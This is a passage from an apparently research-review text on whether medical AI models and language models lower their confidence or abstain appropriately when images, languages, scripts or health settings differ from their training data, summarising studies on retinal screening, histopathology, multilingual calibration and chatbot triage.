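Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina from diabetes, and it can cause blindness. Clinicians grade it from 0 (none) to 4, and patients at grade 2 or above should see an eye specialist. Below, "diseased" means grade 2 or above and "healthy" means grade 0 or 1.

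Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) built a referral test from two public image collections in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. They trained networks on 35,126 photographs from EyePACS, an American collection, and tested them on 2,929 from APTOS, an Indian collection with different patients, different cameras and noisier images.

Without referral, the networks seemed to do better in India than at home in the United States. An ordinary network had an AUC of 87.4% on American photographs and 92.2% on Indian ones. (AUC here is the probability that a random diseased eye gets a higher disease score than a random healthy one, unlike the AUROC used earlier, which compares the confidence of right and wrong answers.) Essentially all the methods met the British health service's minimum standard for automated screening on the Indian photographs, although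 most had failed it on the American ones.

Referring patients exposed a problem that these figures did not show. Each cell below gives the result with no patients referred, then with 50% and 70% referred.

| Method and test photographs | AUC (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, US | 87.4 → 91.1 → 94.9 | 88.6 → 95.9 → 96.5 |
| Ordinary network, India | 92.2 → 80.1 → 55.4 | 86.2 → 87.6 → 85.4 |
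| Monte Carlo dropout, India | 94.0 → 87.4 → 65.3 | 86.8 → 88.1 → 88.2 |
| Ensemble of three networks, India | 94.2 → 91.2 → 67.4 | 87.5 → 92.4 → 90.1 |
| Mean-field variational inference, India | 91.4 → 93.8 → 93.0 | 84.1 → 92.1 → 92.7 |

With the ordinary network, a clinic in India could have referred 70% of its patients and gained no accuracy on the rest, while the AUC fell almost to chance. The AUC also fell with dropout and ensembles. The only method in the table that avoided this problem was mean-field variational inference, which gives every weight in the network a range of values instead of one. But it was among the weakest methods on American photographs, where dropout was the best at every referral rate. A team that chose its method by the American results would therefore have picked dropout, which failed on the Indian patients.

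Accuracy can stay level while AUC collapses, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans, 600 from healthy patients and 400 from diseased ones. It clears 510 of the healthy patients and flags 350 of the diseased ones, for an accuracy of 86%. The clinic then refers the 700 least certain cases. If the model is more confident when it flags patients than when it clears them, the remaining 300 might be 255 diseased patients and 45 healthy ones, all flagged. Accuracy is still 85%, but the model has wrongly flagged every remaining healthy patient. All 300 scores are also bunched near the top of the range, so they barely separate the healthy from the diseased.

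### Why referral failed, and a repair

Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images* and found a similar pattern. Their ordinary network's AUC fell more gradually, from 94% to 91% with half the patients referred and to 82% with 70% referred. With a stronger network, most cases of missed disease had uncertain predictions, so referral would catch them, but many false alarms had confident predictions. Some healthy Indian eyes received more extreme scores on the diseased side than any correctly cleared eye received on the healthy side.

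A more accurate network had the same problem. The researchers pretrained it on unlabeled photographs from both countries to recognize altered copies of the same picture. Its AUC was 95% without referral, but the curve then dropped in the same way. The pretraining had grouped the photographs by country more strongly than by disease.

Of the ten approaches in the main comparison, two produced curves that didn't dip. *Split referral* ranks the flagged scans and the cleared scans separately and refers the same share of each. It needs no retraining or confirmed diagnoses. *Domain-adversarial training* trains the network on labeled American photographs and unlabeled Indian ones, and penalizes it for using features that reveal which country a photograph came from. The table shows averages over all referral rates.

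| Approach | AUC, retina (%) | Accuracy, retina (%) | AUC, chest X-ray (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86.8 | 91.7 | 83.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 87.0 | 93.0 | 82.7 |
| Split referral | 96.4 | 94.4 | 88.0 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 97.9 | 96.0 | 88.2 |

The chest X-ray networks were trained on one public collection and tested on another in which each disease was much rarer. Referral failed on the second collection for three of the five conditions, so the problem isn't limited to eye images.

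Split referral raised the retinal AUC by almost 10 points but accuracy by less than 3. It restores the AUC by keeping correctly cleared patients among the accepted cases, but it also keeps the most confident false alarms. Domain-adversarial training changes the scores themselves, and it cut the expected calibration error from 0.104 to 0.039. It requires a batch of photographs from the new hospital, without their diagnoses, before the model goes into use.

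When referral fails in screening, confident false alarms are less dangerous than confident misses, because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment, while a patient whom the model wrongly clears may go home untreated.

### The RETFound study

RETFound is a large network pretrained on retinal photographs. In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Mardhani (2026) kept it fixed and trained small classifiers on the 1,024 numbers it produces for each image. One classifier was a simplified version of SNGP, a method meant to become less certain as an image gets further from the training examples. Mardhani trained it on 2,930 APTOS photographs, then tested it on another 366 from APTOS and, without retraining, on 1,878 from DDR, a larger collection. All the classifiers did worse on DDR. Mardhani also trained a variational Bayesian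 classifier, which gives its weights a range of values, on DDR's own training photographs.

In each test, Mardhani referred the fifth of cases that were least certain, as measured by entropy. The totals of diseased patients and the last column below are calculated from the study's figures.

| Trained on | Tested on | Missed with no referral | Missed among accepted cases | Expected if the fifth were random |
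|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS (SNGP) | APTOS | 3 of 154 | 0 | 2 |
| APTOS (SNGP) | DDR | 616 of 844 | 519 | 493 |
| DDR (Bayesian) | DDR | 129 of 844 | 72 | 103 |

When 73 of the 366 APTOS patients were referred, the classifier missed no disease among the other 293. This is a good result, but it rests on few cases. The classifier had missed only three patients before referral, and only about 129 of those 293 had disease, so a true miss rate of 2% could still produce zero misses. The figures may also be optimistic because they come from validation photographs, which developers normally use to choose between versions of a model.

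Lowering the cut-off did about as well as referring uncertain cases. When Mardhani flagged everyone with a disease probability of at least 20% instead of 50%, the same classifier missed nobody with the disease and raised 67 false alarms. This sends 221 people to a clinician, compared with 216 under referral (the uncertain cases plus those the model flags). Referral has a larger advantage than these totals suggest if a clinician can settle the uncertain cases from the photograph alone.

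On DDR, the APTOS classifier missed 73% of diseased patients, and referral was worse than chance at finding these missed patients. It was much better at finding false alarms, reducing them from 137 to 59. Ranking patients by the variance of the predictions instead left 478 missed patients, slightly fewer than chance. The AUC was only 58%, so there was little information for any ranking to use.

Referring patients based on the Bayesian classifier's uncertainty cut missed disease on DDR from 129 patients to 72. The classifier had trained on DDR, so this result doesn't show that the method works on a new dataset. Even on DDR, it missed about 10% of the diseased patients among the cases it accepted.

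Mardhani did not train an SNGP classifier on DDR, or train a Bayesian classifier on APTOS and test it on DDR, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the training data. The training data is the more likely cause. Both classifiers used the same numbers from RETFound, and even a plain classifier trained on DDR reached an AUC of 87%, so those numbers contained the necessary information. The APTOS classifier had learned a way of using them that didn't carry over to DDR. Mardhani also cautions that the result applies only to one simplified version of SNGP.

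### Tissue slides and endoscopy

Abstention has looked more dependable on tissue slides, whose appearance varies with each hospital's stain and scanner. The Camelyon17 dataset contains lymph node slides from breast cancer patients at five Dutch clinics, and the model predicts whether a small tile of a slide contains tumor.

Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological images under domain shift*, trained networks on three of the clinics and tested them on the other two. In one version the new clinics used a scanner from the training data, and in the other they used scanners the networks had not seen. In both, rejecting the least confident tiles raised accuracy on the rest. Averaged over all rejection rates, an ordinary network's balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on tumor and on healthy tiles) was 94% at the new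 clinics and 91% at the training clinics. The figure for the training clinics comes from only six slides, so the new slides may have been easier. The study is therefore good evidence about a mild shift but weak evidence about a severe one. Dropout and the other single-model methods did not consistently improve on ordinary confidence.

Rabanser and Papernot saw the shortfall from an ideal ordering widen on tumor images from the same collection. The two results are compatible, because Mehrtens and colleagues tested only whether abstention raised accuracy at all. Confidence can be a worse guide at a new hospital than at the training hospitals and still be much better than chance.

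In a harsher test, reported in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained five networks on 837 images of the digestive tract that all had the same pixel dimensions, then tested the networks' averaged predictions on 5,909 images with other dimensions. Accuracy was 68%, compared with 97% when they split the same collection at random. Keeping only the quarter of images with the most confident predictions raised accuracy to 85%.

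Most of that gain came from normal images. Among the accepted cases, the model correctly classified 98.5% of normal images, up from 85%, but only 61% of abnormal ones, up from 46%. These rates imply that nearly one in five of the accepted images it called normal was abnormal, so a clinic could not have relied on those answers even after sending three-quarters of its images to a doctor.

The study doesn't show how much of this comes from the change in image size. The training set was small, and image size may vary with the organ or the device. All the images also came from one collection, so this was not a test at a new hospital. In a parallel test on the larynx, the most confident quarter of answers were all correct, but a quarter of that test set is only about 18 patients.

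### What decides whether referral works?

The kind of change does not reliably predict whether a model will still refer the right patients. New scanners did little harm in the tissue study, but referral failed in the retinal study, where the cameras and patients were both new. Comparing the studies suggests that two properties of the model's scores matter more, though the studies differ in many other ways and none varied these properties separately.

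One factor is how well the model's scores still separate diseased from healthy patients at the new site. The APTOS classifier's scores barely separated them on DDR, and referral was useless for finding missed disease. The endoscopy model, with an AUC of 72%, was in between. Good separation isn't enough, though, because referral didn't work well for the networks that Band and colleagues tested in India, even though their AUCs were above 90%.

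The other property is whether the cut-off between "healthy" and "diseased" is still in the right place. In a two-way decision, the model's confidence is the score's distance from that cut-off. If all the scores shift in one direction in a new country, the cut-off falls inside one of the groups, and the model misclassifies many patients with high confidence.

Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) measured calibration, but did not test referral, in *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*. They trained several classifiers on Camelyon17 tiles from three hospitals and tested them on tiles from another. The classifiers' expected calibration errors ranged from 0.021 to 0.387. Two Gaussian-process classifiers, which used the same image features but different approximations, separated tumor from healthy tissue almost perfectly, with AUCs of 99.2% and 99.4%. But at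 a cut-off of 0.5, the first missed 3% of tumor tiles and the second missed 30%.

The second classifier's AUC is so high that the tumors it missed must have scored, on average, higher than about 98% of healthy tiles. They were therefore among its least confident "healthy" answers, so referring those answers should catch most of them. Split referral ought to work in this situation, but it can't help when the scores no longer separate tumors from healthy tiles.

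A second experiment by Band and colleagues fits this account. They trained networks on eyes with at most moderate retinopathy and tested them on severe cases. Severe disease mostly looks like a stronger version of moderate disease, so it should push scores further onto the correct side of the cut-off. Referral worked well. Once about half the cases had been referred, the network with dropout classified all the rest correctly. The ordinary network needed a referral rate nearly 20 percentage points higher to do the same.

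### Ungradable photographs in live screening

Deployed retinal screening programs already refer patients whom the software can't assess, usually because the photograph is poor rather than because the diagnosis is uncertain. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated Google's system ARDA, which has screened more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. Eye specialists regraded photographs from 4,537 of these people, taken at 45 sites. ARDA detected 97.0% of severe cases, and the four that it graded too low were still referred to a specialist because it had graded them as moderate. However, the study did not test ARDA in an unfamiliar context, because the system's training data included photographs from three Indian sources.

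ARDA rejected 20.9% of the photographs as ungradable for retinopathy, while the specialists rejected 13.1%. Staff had already tried up to three photographs of each eye and then drops to widen the pupil. The 947 photographs ARDA rejected outnumbered the 674 in which it found moderate or worse retinopathy, and any patient with an ungradable eye got a referral. ARDA rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger ones, possibly because cataracts are more common with age. Its developers had set a strict quality check to protect the accuracy of the diagnoses, and a clinic could loosen it.

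The share of ungradable images varies widely among other programs, from 3% to 24% in *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of systems in clinical use. In one study it covers, the software rejected 36% of images, compared with 16% for an ophthalmologist, and using the software increased referrals by 72%.

A quality check can also be too lenient, so a low rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean the photographs are good. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a system at a community health center in Moga, India, accepted 682 of 686 eyes. Human graders found 50 of the eyes ungradable, 21 of them with cataracts, but the system rejected only 8% of those 50. It also detected only 26.5% of cases of macular edema, a swelling that threatens central vision.

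Human graders are an imperfect standard for judging photo quality. In Thailand's national program, specialists reviewed a sample of photographs on which the software and the regional graders disagreed about quality. The specialists agreed with the software 71% of the time, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*.

Published accuracy figures often leave out patients whose images are ungradable. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review of screening in low- and middle-income countries in which about 30 studies excluded ungradable images from their results. Without the rejection rate, a clinic can't tell how many patients such figures cover.

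*Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a system in a context quite unlike its training. The system's developers had used photographs that experts took in hospitals, with fixed cameras and widened pupils. In the evaluation, field workers with little training went from house to house in 20 regions of India and photographed 11,199 people with a handheld camera, without drops to widen their pupils. The system recognized 65% of the ungradable eyes and gave a diagnosis for the other 35%. About 41% of the eyes it rejected as ungradable were gradable. It flagged 63% of the eyes with disease that needed a specialist, and only 30% of the eyes it flagged had such disease.

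## Do language models lower their confidence in languages and health settings they handle badly?

Language models usually lower their confidence in languages they handle badly, but often by less than their accuracy falls. There is less evidence on health settings, because researchers who test triage mostly score the advice and not the model's confidence in it.

### The same questions in 14 languages

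The largest comparison concerns *decision models*, which are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option of a fixed question instead of writing text. Software uses them, usually with a threshold, to route requests, choose tools or block harmful messages. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 of the 27 highest-ranked open models on a public leaderboard in November 2026. The leaderboard ranks them on English questions only.

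A Tamil test may contain harder questions than an English one, so Du and colleagues compared the same questions in English and in other languages. They used 1,880 English questions and 23,746 counterparts in 13 languages, on tasks such as factual knowledge, reading comprehension and spotting toxic text.

Every model was less accurate in every other language than in English. On average, accuracy fell by 3.5 points and confidence by 1.8. For each model, the researchers then found the lowest confidence threshold at which its accepted English answers were 95% accurate, and applied that threshold to the other languages. The table shows seven of the 13.

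| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Mean of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

In Tamil, the error rate on accepted cases doubled from 5% to 10%, while coverage fell only from 85% to 80%. As with the invented leaf-disease model, someone monitoring only coverage would have noticed little change.

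The Tamil average combines two very different groups of models. Eight were adapted from the same general language model, or base, called Qwen3.8, and they lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points in Tamil. The other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7 points. One developer's two models, built on different bases, lost 15.0 and 3.0 points. A model's base predicted its losses much better than its rank on the English leaderboard did.

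The gap between English and other languages also depended on the task. Models identified the topic of a text about as well in other languages as in English, but they lost 9.8 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 37 points on recognizing toxic text in Swahili. Triage also depends on what a message implies, so it may be more like the harder tasks than like identifying topics, but Du and colleagues did not test it.

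### What local labels can repair

A developer can set a separate threshold for accepting answers in each language, given enough labeled examples in that language. Du and colleagues tested this on new items. With the English threshold, accepted answers in other languages were 92.5% accurate. Using 50 labeled items per language to set separate thresholds raised this to 93.7%, using 200 raised it to 94.7%, and using 500 raised it to 94.9%.

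Setting a separate threshold for each language reduces the share of questions the models can answer. To reach 95% accuracy, they could answer only 73% of questions on average and 60% in Tamil. At those average rates, a Tamil service using the English threshold would answer 800 of 1,000 questions and get 80 wrong. With a Tamil threshold, it would answer 600 and get 30 wrong. Of the 200 additional questions it referred, the model would have answered 50 incorrectly and 150 correctly.

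This many correct answers go to a person because confidence also ranked answers less well in Tamil. AUROC fell from 89.5% in English to 85.3%, and a new threshold can't change the order of the cases. Temperature scaling with 500 labels per language cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.1% to 2.9%. Reusing the temperature fitted on English overcorrected and left the models 2.1 points underconfident in the other languages.

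### What fine-tuning changed

Published models differ in base model, training data and method all at once. To separate the effects of these differences, Du and colleagues fine-tuned three base models themselves, in 81 runs. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.8 was already 21.4 points less accurate in Tamil than in English, while another base model, Gemma 4, was only 3.9 points less accurate.

Fine-tuning improved calibration more than it improved accuracy. Before fine-tuning, Gemma 4 was as confident in other languages as in English, although it made more errors in them. After fine-tuning, it was less confident in other languages than in English, but not by enough to match its lower accuracy. Its expected calibration error outside English dropped from 17% to about 10%, while the accuracy gap between English and other languages hardly changed.

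Training data in the weak language helped where the loss was large. When 2,000 of the 24,000 training items were in Tamil instead of English, Qwen3.8's Tamil loss shrank from 19.6 to 13.9 points, and 8,000 Tamil items reduced it to 11.9. Training all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on did no better. A smaller loss may still be possible, because two published models built on a third base, Qwen3.5, lose only 4.6 points in Tamil. The researchers' own versions of Qwen3.5 never got below 9.6, so the published models' developers probably had a better training method or better data.

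Training a model on English data can improve or worsen its performance in another language. Training Qwen3.8 on English mathematics problems raised its accuracy on Tamil mathematics from 56% to 84%. But training it on English examples of judging search results lowered its accuracy on the same task in Tamil from 94% to 67%. Its English accuracy changed by less than 3 points, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the drop in Tamil.

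### Tests that a language model translated

A team without Tamil test questions can have a language model translate English ones. Du and colleagues used a language model to translate a fifth of their non-English items. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points on those items, compared with 4.1 points on human translations. The two groups covered different tasks, so the researchers also had all 25 models answer the same questions in both translations as a control.

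The language model's translation was easier than the human one in all 23 comparisons, and clearly easier in 12. On a reading test, accuracy averaged 98.8% in English, 97.7% on the language model's translations and 94.1% on human translations. In Tamil, accuracy was 15.3 points below English on the human translation but only 6.2 points below on the language model's. The models were also less overconfident on the language model's translations, so a test built from them would understate both the drop in accuracy and the overconfidence. This is probably because language models translate closely, and text that follows English wording is easier for models trained mostly on English. Human translations are also an imperfect standard, since a translator's mistake can make a question harder than the original.

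### Indonesia's regional languages

Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe AI, stayed calibrated in languages it handled badly. In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) tested whether it could name the sentiment or emotion in sentences that people had translated from Indonesian into Indonesia's regional languages. Jev was up to 37 points less accurate on the translations than on the Indonesian originals, with the largest loss in Buginese.

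Before opening the test data, Fadli and colleagues predicted that Jev's ECE would be higher in the regional languages. It was lower in two of the three collections, by 3.6 and 2.0 points, and not clearly different in the third. Jev's confidence fell roughly as much as its accuracy.

This is consistent with the larger study, in which calibration varied considerably even among models with the same base. The most accurate of the 25 models became only 0.1 points more overconfident outside English. But Fadli and colleagues cite an audit that found Jev's calibration error was three times as high in Russian as in English.

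Jev's confidence was still a worse guide to which answers to accept in regional languages than in Indonesian. Fadli and colleagues ranked the answers by confidence and averaged the error rate among accepted answers over every possible share accepted. This average was 4 to 9 points higher for regional languages in all three collections. They conclude that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well in these languages, but their measure also rises when a model makes more mistakes, even if its ranking is equally good. Either way, a confidence threshold chosen on Indonesian text would let through more errors in regional languages.

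AUROC gives cleaner evidence on ranking because it does not automatically rise or fall with accuracy. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight families of smaller models on exam questions in 15 languages. AUROC was 6 to 16 points lower outside English in all eight. The direction of the calibration error was much less consistent. LLaMA3 was well calibrated in English and underconfident elsewhere, whereas Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. In a new language, worse ranking is therefore more likely than overconfidence.

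### Right answers that the threshold rejects

A threshold can also fail by rejecting correct answers. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested decision services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity on 1,000 voice assistant requests, each in 51 languages. The services chose the purpose of each request from 59 options, such as setting an alarm, and the researchers accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.9. OpenAI's service correctly identified a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, with confidences of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively. The threshold would have sent the Swahili and Javanese requests to a person.

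When a service answered a request correctly in both English and another language, it accepted the English version more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. Accepted answers were rarely wrong in any language, with an error rate of at most 8.2%. On OpenAI's service, the problem was not visible in the expected calibration error (ECE), which in every language was within 1.8 points of the English figure, even though coverage (the share of requests accepted) was up to 32 points lower.

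Lower confidence outside English is partly justified, because the services made more errors there. To allow for this, Yao and colleagues fitted a separate confidence threshold for each language to the same 5% error rate. English coverage was still 17 to 19 points above the average of the other languages, which again suggests that confidence ranks answers less well in those languages.

Their results also show why an average over many languages can make a label budget look safer than it is. When they used 300 labels to set a language's threshold for 5% error, the error on new requests exceeded 5% about half the time. This is expected when a threshold is set right at the limit, because chance pushes the error above 5% about as often as below it. A more careful team would use a threshold only if a statistical test gave 90% confidence that the error was at most 5%. With 300 labels, the researchers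 found such a threshold in 63% of trials on Microsoft's service, 55% on Perplexity's and 11% on OpenAI's.

### Does translating the input help?

Yao and colleagues also had a language model translate every request into English before it reached the service. For requests answered correctly in both English and the other language, the difference in acceptance between the two shrank to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. The table shows the effect in Swahili at the 0.9 threshold.

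| Service | English coverage | Swahili coverage, original → translated | Swahili accepted-case error, original → translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59% | 36% → 58% | 5.8% → 7.1% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 41% → 72% | 5.2% → 4.8% |
| Perplexity | 78% | 48% → 76% | 4.0% → 6.1% |

Some of the extra coverage came with more errors. When every threshold was refitted to a 5% error rate, English coverage was still 7 to 14 points higher after translation. On OpenAI's service, other languages' gain in coverage at that error rate was too small to distinguish from chance.

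The requests were originally written in English, so translating them back into English might have just restored the original wording. The benefit remained when the researchers excluded the 18% of translations that matched the original exactly. They also tested requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages. Among requests the services answered correctly in both versions, they accepted the human English translations 25 to 33 percentage points more often than the originals.

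In Indonesia, machine translation mostly did not help. Fadli and colleagues used a small model to translate sentences from regional languages into Indonesian. Jev's accuracy fell in 6 of 13 tests, but it rose by 11.7 points in Buginese, where Jev was weakest. The two studies used different translators, target languages and tasks. Either the poorer translator or the subtler task could explain why their results disagree. Translation seems most useful where the model is weak in the original language and the translator is not.

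Translation also carries a risk for a triage system that relies on the model's confidence. If the translator drops a symptom, the model receives a fluent English message, and nothing in it would lower the model's confidence.

### Triage messages in Roman script

Hindi and Telugu speakers often type their languages in Roman letters, with improvised spelling. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 3,156 WhatsApp messages that mothers, pregnant women and caregivers had sent to a maternal-health charity in India. The messages were in English, five Indian languages and Nepali, and more than half were in Nepali or an Indian language typed in Roman letters. The models had to label each message "emergency", "non-emergency" or "insufficient information".

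F1 was 5 to 12 points lower in Roman script than in native scripts. The difference varied by language. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model overall, F1 fell from 84.8% to 81.6% in Hindi and from 78.6% to 61.4% in Marathi. Across the five best models, the share of missed emergencies was 6.5% in native scripts and 7.7% in Roman script.

The "insufficient information" label works much like abstention, and the models used it more where they performed worse. When another label was correct, they still chose it for 11% of native-script messages and 20% of Roman-script messages. In one example, a woman asked in Roman-script Hindi what to do and avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o correctly described this as a general question with no symptoms, then chose "insufficient information" instead of "non-emergency".

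The label is a poor signal of an unfamiliar script because its definition concerns vague messages. Someone who sees only the label can't tell whether to ask the sender what a vague message means or to find a colleague who can read a clear message in difficult spelling. All five models agreed on 60% of native-script messages and 52% of Roman-script ones, a further hint that Roman script was harder for them.

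The reference answers have a serious weakness. They came from a majority vote of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-80B, which were also among the models under test. When voting, the three had the extra help of seeing the charity's reply to each message. On 300 messages labeled by people with clinical backgrounds, the vote had an overall F1 of 89.8%, but it identified only 47% of the messages that the labelers considered too vague. The study may therefore have counted some correct uses of "insufficient information" as wrong.

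A conversion test suggests that script still causes much of the difference. When GPT-4o rewrote the Roman-script messages in native script, its F1 rose from 75.3% to 80.1%, close to its 81.3% on messages users had typed in native script. Conversion closed about three-quarters of Llama 4's gap, which was smaller. Translating the messages into English helped less. Roman-script messages that included English words were also easier, with an average F1 of 80.3%, compared with 70.4% for those without.

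A few local examples can greatly improve accuracy in such settings. Tenga and Kholief (2026), in *LinguaTriage*, trained classifiers to sort symptom descriptions in Lingala, a Central African language, into three levels of urgency. The best one had an F1 of 0.974 on held-out examples from their own small dataset, but accuracy on outside data was near chance. Adding 100 examples of that kind to the training data raised accuracy on outside data to 79%.

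### Fever in Nigeria and health workers' questions in Rwanda

Two African studies tested health settings that are probably rare in the models' training data. In Nigeria, *IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 fever cases generated from the statistics of 1,200 real visits to primary health centers in Oyo State. The models had to choose between immediate referral, same-day referral and treatment on the spot. Four gave answers that the scoring program could read, and they were right in 39% to 67.5% of cases. Half of the cases called for immediate referral, so always choosing it would have scored 50%, more than two of the four models did.

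The study also reports a "safety score" of 100% for every model. This means only that no model recommended treating on the spot when the patient needed immediate referral. Sending someone with meningitis to a hospital later that day counts as safe. An answer the program couldn't read also counts as safe, which is why two models with accuracies of 1% or less still score 100%.

One of the study's authors, who founded a triage platform that runs on Claude Sonnet, assigned all the correct answers, and Claude Sonnet ranked first. The study did not compare these cases with similar ones from a more familiar health system, so the low accuracy may come from the difficulty of the cases rather than the setting. The models were also not prompted to state their confidence or to abstain.

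The Rwandan results are more encouraging. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 clinical questions from community health workers in four districts. Experts scored the answers to 524 of them from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria that could apply to any written medical advice. The best two models averaged about 4.5, and all five scored higher than local clinicians. The models' scores declined only slightly when they answered in Kinyarwanda.

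Models therefore don't always give much worse answers in an unfamiliar language. But this result measures the average quality of written answers, which can stay high even when a model makes a few dangerous mistakes. The result also doesn't show whether the models would have expressed more doubt about their worst answers.

### The ChatGPT Health stress test

The best-known triage test of 2026 covered hard cases but did not vary the language or place. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) examined the health service that OpenAI had launched that January. They ran 60 written cases in 16 versions each, for 960 responses, varying details such as the patient's race and access to care. In 52% of its responses to emergencies, the service recommended less urgent care than doctors had judged necessary. The researchers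 wrote all the prompts in English and ran them in the northeastern United States. They plan to study non-English use, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*.

The 52% under-triage rate comes from only two medical scenarios. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* shows that the service under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. It did not under-triage any of four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, in 128 responses. It also erred toward caution, recommending a doctor in 65% of responses to cases that patients could safely have monitored at home.

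Some of the missing caution appeared in the service's explanations. In one ketoacidosis case, it named the condition and warned that it could progress, but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The prompt limited how the service could express doubt, because it required one of four letters and a confidence percentage, even if the service would normally ask a question first.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) responded by giving the same 60 cases to six other models in several formats. On the emergencies behind the 52% figure, 17% of these models' responses to the original prompt were under-triaged. When the message was rewritten as a patient might write it, the under-triage rate was 21% if the models had to choose a letter and 50% if they could answer freely.

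The 50% figure is less serious than it looks, because all the free answers that counted as under-triage advised same-day care, which the scoring treated as less than an emergency. On the same emergencies, 60% of free answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient should check or report. That is a reasonable way to handle missing information, but a test that ends after one message can't show whether it works.

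The answer format did not always shift the results in the same direction. In an earlier experiment with a newly written asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care in 4 of 25 trials but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it answered freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself and used only one of the 16 versions of each case, so their results don't overturn the 52% for that product. But they show that one fixed prompt is a poor basis for conclusions about language models in general.

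Newer chatbots still under-triage, though their rates aren't directly comparable with earlier ones because the cases differ. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. In high-risk cases, the rates rose to 8%, 16% and 22%.

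*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots' stated confidence did not signal such errors. The researchers asked each chatbot to give advice and rate its confidence. Of 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged, so a threshold on these ratings would have caught none of those errors.

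The confidence a model states in words or numbers is sometimes more informative than this. Fadli and colleagues asked Claude and GPT models to state a probability for every possible sentiment label of a sentence in a regional Indonesian language, and the stronger models' probabilities ranked their answers well by how likely they were to be correct. The finer scale may have helped, or models may find it easier to judge their own answers on sentiment tasks.

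### What an option to abstain changes

The stress test did not allow ChatGPT Health to decline. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when models can decline. Their benchmark, MedAbstain, uses multiple-choice questions from medical exams, all in English. Each question comes in four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with key information removed by GPT-4.1-mini, and one with both changes.

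The study measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. A larger set means more uncertainty. For most models, adding an option to abstain enlarged the sets much more than removing information from the question did. The models abstained most when the question included that option and was also missing information.

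This suggests that designers should give models an explicit option to abstain, because a model's uncertainty may not be visible otherwise. But the comparison of set sizes probably overstates the effect, because the extra option gives each set one more answer to include. Sets can therefore grow even if the model's confidence in the medical answers has not fallen.

Larger models did not consistently abstain better. Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step made little difference, and Qwen models abstained slightly less often with their reasoning mode on.

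The models also failed to abstain in most cases that called for it. Human annotators reviewed a sample of the questions with missing information and judged abstention appropriate in 77.55% of them, but the model under review abstained in only 13.16% of those cases. When it did abstain, the annotators agreed 71.43% of the time. These percentages match a sample of 49 questions in which abstention was appropriate for 38 and the model abstained on 7, including 5 of the 38. Abstaining on 7 questions at random would have been right about as often, so this sample gives no sign that the model chose better than chance.

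## Can a separate check recognize unfamiliar inputs?

A separate check can usually recognize inputs that look nothing like the training data, such as a kidney scan sent to a lung model, but it often misses smaller differences. Even a check that caught every unfamiliar input would not show which answers are wrong, because models get some unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong.

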